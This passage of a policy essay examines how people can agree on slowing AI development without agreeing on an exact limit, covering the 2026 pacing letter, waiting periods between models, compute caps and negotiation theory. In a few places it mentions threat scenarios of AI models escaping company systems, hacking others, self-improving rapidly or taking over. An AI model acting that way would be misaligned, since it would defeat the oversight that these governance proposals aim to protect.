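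On the first question, the embryo proposal does fairly well. In 1990 nobody could study a living 20-day embryo in the laboratory, so Parliament had little reason to weigh the benefits. Those benefits may now be within reach. But Smajdor warns that the scientists who promise them also stand to gain, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. In *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*, the bioethicist Ben Hurlbut adds that valuable discoveries do not by themselves justify crossing an ethical boundary. He says that no one may destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain, even if the person consents and medicine is certain to benefit.

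The second question is harder for the proposal. The case for 28 days gives a reason to stop there, because scientists can get tissue in other ways after that. The Nuffield Council's working group added two days to improve the chance of seeing the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finish closing, but there will be something worth studying just after 30 days too. The group also considered 56 days, which would let researchers study how the organs interact, but found less public support for it. That support may grow as people get used to 30. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell biologist who favors the extension, gives a stronger reason to stop. He says an embryo is still a long way from being able to feel pain at 30 days, but not so far at 56 days.

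The step from 28 to 30 days looks trivial, but Parliament has to judge the change from the original limit, and 30 days is more than twice that. The proposal does best on the last question. The Cambridge team stopped at the legal limit, and supporters of a longer one are asking Parliament for permission in advance. So far this looks more like revision than erosion. If Parliament agrees to 30 days and researchers soon ask for 56 because of the discoveries just beyond, the critics will have a much stronger case.

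The same questions apply to AI. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached the Critical threshold, so the company bound by the limit was deciding whether to change it just as it began to matter. The European Union's 10²⁵ threshold is less clear-cut. Raising it because many more models now exceed it would be a revision if the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models, but erosion if it is meant to catch a fixed level of danger.

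Legislators can make the limit harder to erode when they first write the law. They can say what evidence would justify moving it in either direction, and require any proposed change to be judged against the original limit. They can also require a delay of, say, a year before an increase takes effect. A company with a training run ready to start would then gain less by lobbying for a higher limit, and legislators would have time to change their minds.

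## Agreeing on a direction without agreeing on the line

A legislature can protect a limit only after agreeing on one, and people who worry about AI want limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. But people often know that something is too fast without knowing what speed would be right, so this disagreement is not in itself a reason for governments to do nothing until the experts settle on a number. If a driver is doing 80 miles an hour on an icy road, two passengers can both ask for less, even if one would prefer 30 and the other 50.

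Supervaluationists would call "80 is too fast" true because it holds under every admissible speed limit. If the admissible limits run from 30 to 50, "40 is too fast" holds under only some of them. So the passengers can be sure that 80 is too fast without having a firm opinion about 40. The driver can't refute them by asking why 50 is all right and 51 isn't, because they never claimed that the limit was 50.

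### Five parties

Suppose five parties are negotiating a limit on AI, on a scale where each unit is a doubling of training compute. Their preferred limits are 11, 12, 14, 17 and 19. Without an agreement, development will continue to 25. Assume each party prefers outcomes closer to its own limit.

All five parties would rather stop at 19 than go on to 25. The strictest party thinks 19 is eight doublings too high, but 25 would be fourteen too high. The most permissive party wants to stop at exactly 19. They can all agree to this limit without changing their minds about where the danger begins. It would keep the largest legal training run to a sixty-fourth of the size it would otherwise have reached.

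Below 19, they no longer all agree.

| Proposed move | Parties in favor |
|---|---|
| From 25 to 19 | All five |
| From 19 to 17 | Those at 11, 12, 14 and 17 |
| From 17 to 14 | Those at 11, 12 and 14 |
| From 14 to 12 | Those at 11 and 12 |

If a majority could decide, the limit would fall to 14, the middle party's choice. If every party has a veto, it stops at 19. Either way there is a stopping place, which a sorites argument lacks. A strict party can't push the limit lower by arguing that everyone already agreed lower is better, because they agreed only that 19 is better than 25. To go below 19, it has to ask them again, and one of them will say no.

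The party at 19 may still worry about later moves. It would choose 14 over 25 if those were the only options, since 14 is five units from its own limit and 25 is six. But 12 is seven units away, so if it expects the others to keep pushing until they reach 12, it should refuse the first move, even though that move would put the limit exactly where it wants it. This is one of Volokh's slippery slopes. A credible guarantee that the limit won't fall below 14 could persuade the party at 19 to take part.

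The assumption that nearer is better can also fail. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009): someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red. In the AI debate, wolajacy fears that any pause would lose superintelligence for good, and so might prefer no limit to one in the middle. Someone who wants a complete halt might reject a weak limit for fear that it would make voters think the problem was solved. Both fears could be mistaken, but neither is irrational, so a negotiator may be wrong to assume that everyone will welcome a small step toward their own position.

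Unanimity also depends on who is counted. If a sixth party would put the limit at 30, the agreement at 19 disappears. Anyone who says that "everyone" agrees about the direction should therefore say who they mean. It would be cheating to rule the sixth party's line inadmissible just because it spoils the result.

### The same choice for different reasons

More broadly, Sen complains that political philosophers have spent too much effort describing a perfectly just society. People choosing between two policies need to compare them, and a description of the ideal may not help. We can tell which of two smaller mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest in the world. Sen points out that the campaigners against slavery could agree that it was intolerable while disagreeing about much else, and that they did not think abolishing it would make the world perfectly just.

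Sen accepts that such comparisons will leave some pairs of options unranked, because reasonable ways of ranking them conflict. When every reasonable way of ranking two options puts the same one first, people can act on that ranking. In the example, 19 ranks above 25, but 17 and 19 stay unranked until the parties find some other way to decide, such as a vote.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied how people agree despite having different theories. He notes that people who want to protect an endangered species may feel a duty to nature, care about the stability of an ecosystem, or hope the species will turn out to contain a useful medicine. They can pass a law together without settling which reason is right. Similarly, judges on the same court often agree on who wins a case while disagreeing about the philosophy behind the ruling.

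People can also agree on a principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Nearly everyone supports equality, for instance, but people disagree about affirmative action. This is a much weaker kind of agreement, because it breaks down as soon as people have to apply the principle. Neither kind shows that the people who agree are right, since they may share a mistake or may have left out the people their agreement would harm.

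An agreement can also leave the timing open. In 2023 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for conditional pauses, which begin only if some stated condition is met. People with very different forecasts can support such a pause. Someone who expects the warning signs next year gets a promise that developers will stop when they appear, while someone who thinks they will never appear expects that developers will never have to stop. They still have to agree on what would count as a warning sign, which may be nearly as hard as agreeing on a limit.

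### The July letter

The main test of this approach so far has been the 2026 debate about pacing AI development. In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

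The letter requests tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", according to Fortune (2026), but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. People could therefore sign without agreeing on whether that time had come. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Shah also appears in akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026), which shows that nearly a quarter of the early signatories stayed anonymous. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

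The signatories gave very different reasons. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, mostly wants everyone to know that everyone else sees a need to coordinate, and would like companies to start designing the tools themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world must slow down to survive.

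Sawyer and Gao would probably never agree on a limit. But they could both sign the letter, because a method for checking how much computing a company uses would help both a government that wanted to slow down a little in an emergency and one that wanted to stop. In this way, the letter resembles Sunstein's law to protect a species.

Critics of the letter think it also hides important disagreements. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a complaint by Nate Soares of MIRI about the phrase "address emerging risks". Soares suspects that readers will think of models that break out of a company's systems and hack other companies, while many signatories mean machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defends it, arguing that a more explicit letter would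 have had fewer signatures.

He is right if the purpose is to start the preparations, since both groups need much the same tools. The ambiguity will cause trouble later, when somebody has to decide whether to use those tools. A government that thinks it has joined an effort to prevent hacking may be unwilling to halt development over a danger nobody has seen yet. The letter also lacks the trigger that a conditional pause would have, so its signers can disagree about when to slow down without breaking a promise.

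The number of signatures is weaker evidence of opinion inside the companies than the headlines suggested. In a count reproduced by Mowshowitz, Andrew Trask estimated that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. Senior researchers signed in larger proportions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. But nobody knows how many of the other employees disagreed with the letter and how many had not read it.

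### From a slogan to a proposal

Amodei's September essay called for companies to slow down now, a position the letter had avoided. He thought the extra time would be useful, as he believed it would not have been in 2023. He proposed that outside evaluators get nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

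The essay drew support from people who agree on little else. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed it within hours. Rao (2026) supported the idea as an accelerationist in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants AI as soon as possible can agree with someone who dreads it that development should go more slowly this year, if they fear that an accident would set the technology back.

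Others accepted the direction but objected to the person proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and calls the race between a handful of lightly regulated companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not want the AI industry to regulate itself. This dispute is about who should set the pace of AI development, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on what the pace should be.

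Amodei got more specific in the November essay, where he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can put a new model to work on the next one. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. With a waiting period, a legislature doesn't have to draw a line directly on the spectrum of recursive self-improvement by deciding how much of the research a model may do. Amodei also wants to let a qualified agency increase the delay substantially.

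### What a waiting period does

A waiting period has little effect when models contribute little to research, and its effect grows as they contribute more. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster than the old one. If they have to use the old one for 14 days, they do work that would have taken nearly 12 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. If it would make them ten times as fast, they lose more than twelve.

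So nobody has to decide where on the spectrum self-improvement becomes dangerous. The rule tightens automatically as AI takes over more of the work. It also limits how many generations of models can follow one another if each needs the help of the last. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the models are. A 14-day wait allows 26, far more than any company now produces.

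Some vague terms remain. The legal version would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Anthropic's version covers research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, and Parekh reports that safety and security work can continue during the 14 days. But research that makes a model better at following instructions could make it both safer and more useful, and a company under pressure will be tempted to call it safety research.

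The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland gives the figures for waiting periods, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out the group's proposal to cap computing.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
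| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| Cap of 15% on the share of computing used for capabilities research | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

These are rough figures. Lifland's are the midpoints of wide ranges, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A law that covered only significantly better models would gain less. The group wants AI to slow down much more than this, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of a 14-day wait, though it may have some reason to exaggerate those of its own cap.

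Olle Häggström (2026) makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control, and that all progress stops during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 extra days. Häggström is angrier than Lifland about the result, although Lifland's estimates are lower, partly because they account for researchers continuing to work with the older models during the wait.

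Häggström had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He took Amodei to be proposing a speed of about 50. He revised this to 85 after reading the November essay, and he thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

Häggström agrees with Amodei that 90 is too fast, and says that in other circumstances he would be grateful for three extra months of life. But he objects that Anthropic could also choose to stop. Agreeing on a direction can therefore win support for a first step, but it can't make that step seem adequate to someone who thinks the car is about to go over the edge.

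Amodei replies, in effect, that Anthropic has competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he calls its six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström answers that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. If Anthropic's restraint let a less careful company take the lead, the delay could make matters worse, but that would be a reason to want a law with a longer wait, not to think that 14 days is enough.

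People with very different goals come close to agreeing on a legally required wait. Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause, yet Lifland calls his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days "a good first step". Four months earlier, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months before. That is at least three times as long as Amodei's proposal, but both sides can support 60 days over none and argue about a longer wait afterward.

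### Capping the computing instead

Larsen and Dean would slow AI development by limiting its inputs. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing for research on making models more capable and 19% for serving customers. Under a cap, the share for capabilities research would drop to about 19% and the share for customers would rise to 51%, which would also leave more for safety research. The company could keep its chips in use and its customers satisfied while taking longer to develop its next model.

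First, each company would have to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean argue that almost any form of pacing needs something like this, because a company could otherwise obey a rule on some of its chips and ignore it on others.

The sorting is an obvious target for the objector, since many jobs fall in between. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. They would include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That still leaves difficult cases, but they argue that the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't use the computing outside the cap to make its models much more capable. This is a good way to judge a vague rule. If a thousand misclassified jobs would hardly speed up the next model,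 disputes about them aren't urgent, but if ten would cancel the slowdown, the rule needs a better definition.

A cap slows research by humans as well as by AI, so unlike a waiting period, it slows progress even if models contribute little. It may also appeal to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will happen. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg suggested moving some of Meta's computing from research to running its existing models, and that the technology investor David Sacks, who is skeptical about recursive self-improvement, made a similar point about using more computing for good products. An investor who wants revenue could support the same cap as a researcher who fears extinction.

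Larsen and Dean do not expect a year's delay alone to prevent AI from taking over, but they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. The 15% figure is easy to adjust, and their graphic includes a slider that runs from "Faster" to "Slower". Nobody could show that 15% is right and 16% is wrong, but supporters of either figure can agree that 64% is too much.

Some ways of measuring the pace would let risk accumulate. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a later, more ambitious rule that might require companies to keep the existential risk they create below 1% a month. If each month's risk were independent, a year at just under that level would carry a total risk of more than 11%, so an agreed monthly pace should come with an agreed limit on the total risk.

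### What does pacing mean?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks this debate has been too comfortable. He supports some form of pacing and expects governments to try it soon. But he says that "no one knows what that means", so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits their proposals wouldn't bring. He argues that it is easy to say one wants to pace the frontier and much harder to defend any particular way of doing it.

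The proposals support his point. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Lifland and colleagues define it as controlling when AI above a certain capability level arrives, and the first of their four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Leicht himself describes pacing as choosing how fast development goes, and contrasts it with a pause. People who support "pacing" could therefore disagree about whether a company may train its next model.

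Leicht distinguishes three kinds of limit. Input limits cap resources such as computing, safety gates are tests a company has to pass before going further, and speed limits restrict how much progress it may make in a given time. He thinks that lasting success will require all three, one after another. A company can meet one limit and not another. One with excellent safeguards that wanted to release a much more capable model every month would pass the safety gate each time but exceed the speed limit, and the reverse could be true of a slow company with poor safeguards.

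Asking each side about a case like this one can show whether they agree about pacing or only use the same word. If they give the same answer for different reasons, they have the useful kind of agreement that Sunstein described.

Leicht also argues that vagueness is risky. If governments become alarmed before anyone has worked out a sensible method, he expects them to use a crude one, such as shutting down one or two companies or banning the release of new models. He thinks pacing could spare the industry a harsher crackdown. The people most likely to dislike a detailed proposal now may therefore gain the most from one.

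The sorites objection can return here as "why 14 days and not 15?" Fifteen would do just as well. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment, Lifland thinks it is useful partly as practice, and no one's case for waiting depends on one extra day. It is harder to explain why Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive recommends that the law require at least 60. Competition may explain the difference, but anyone who accepts that explanation should expect the company to wait much longer once its rivals have to do the same.

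### People who reject the direction

Some people don't want to slow down at all, or don't want anyone to force them to. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's September essay. In the example, such a person would put the limit at 25 or above, and the logic of admissible lines gives them no reason to lower it. Supporters of a limit have to give them evidence that AI is dangerous, offer them something in return, or outvote them.

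Others object to how a limit would be enforced. At the DealBook Summit in November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

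Hodak could believe this and still be glad if AI slowed down for some other reason. The five parties compared only how high each limit was, but his objection shows that enforcement matters too. A party might prefer no limit to a limit of 19 with inspectors in every data center, even if it would accept the same limit with gentle enforcement. Hendrycks might be able to answer part of the objection, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs and inspectors could ignore everyone else. That answer gets weaker as the computing needed for a given capability falls. Supporters of a voluntary 14-day wait don't have to answer the objection yet, but supporters of a legal wait have to explain how officials would know what a company was doing with its newest model.

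### What has to be in the agreement

The method works only if the parties share a direction they can state without the word "pacing". "Companies should wait longer than they do now before using a new model to build the next one" is clear enough for people to accept or reject. So is "companies should spend a smaller share of their computing on making models more capable". Someone could reasonably accept one of these and reject the other.

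They also need a first step that every necessary party prefers to the present course. It should be large enough to matter, and it will usually be close to what the least enthusiastic party would choose. A 60-day wait fits better than a nine-month one, at least while supporters need votes from Amodei's side. The stricter parties lose nothing by accepting it if they remain free to ask for more, and they can say openly that they think it is too little.

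Nobody can tell whether the first step slowed anything down without a measure, which should track the result as well as the sacrifice. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, for instance, would gain only a few days by Lifland's estimate. Audited figures on computing would show whether a company had changed what it was doing. Lifland and colleagues would also have the government measure capabilities, perhaps with an index that combines many tests, and adjust the limits according to the results. An index can show whether progress has slowed since the rule began, though not how much slowing is enough.

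Finally, they should set a date for review. The strictest parties need it because they have accepted a step they consider too small, and without a date the others could leave it there forever. The most permissive party needs to know that the limit won't tighten whenever the news frightens somebody. At the review, they should use the pace before the agreement as a fixed baseline. The July letter has no measure or date, which was reasonable for a request to start work on the tools. A law that imposed a waiting period from January 2027 could require a review a year later, when there would probably be several new models to judge it by.
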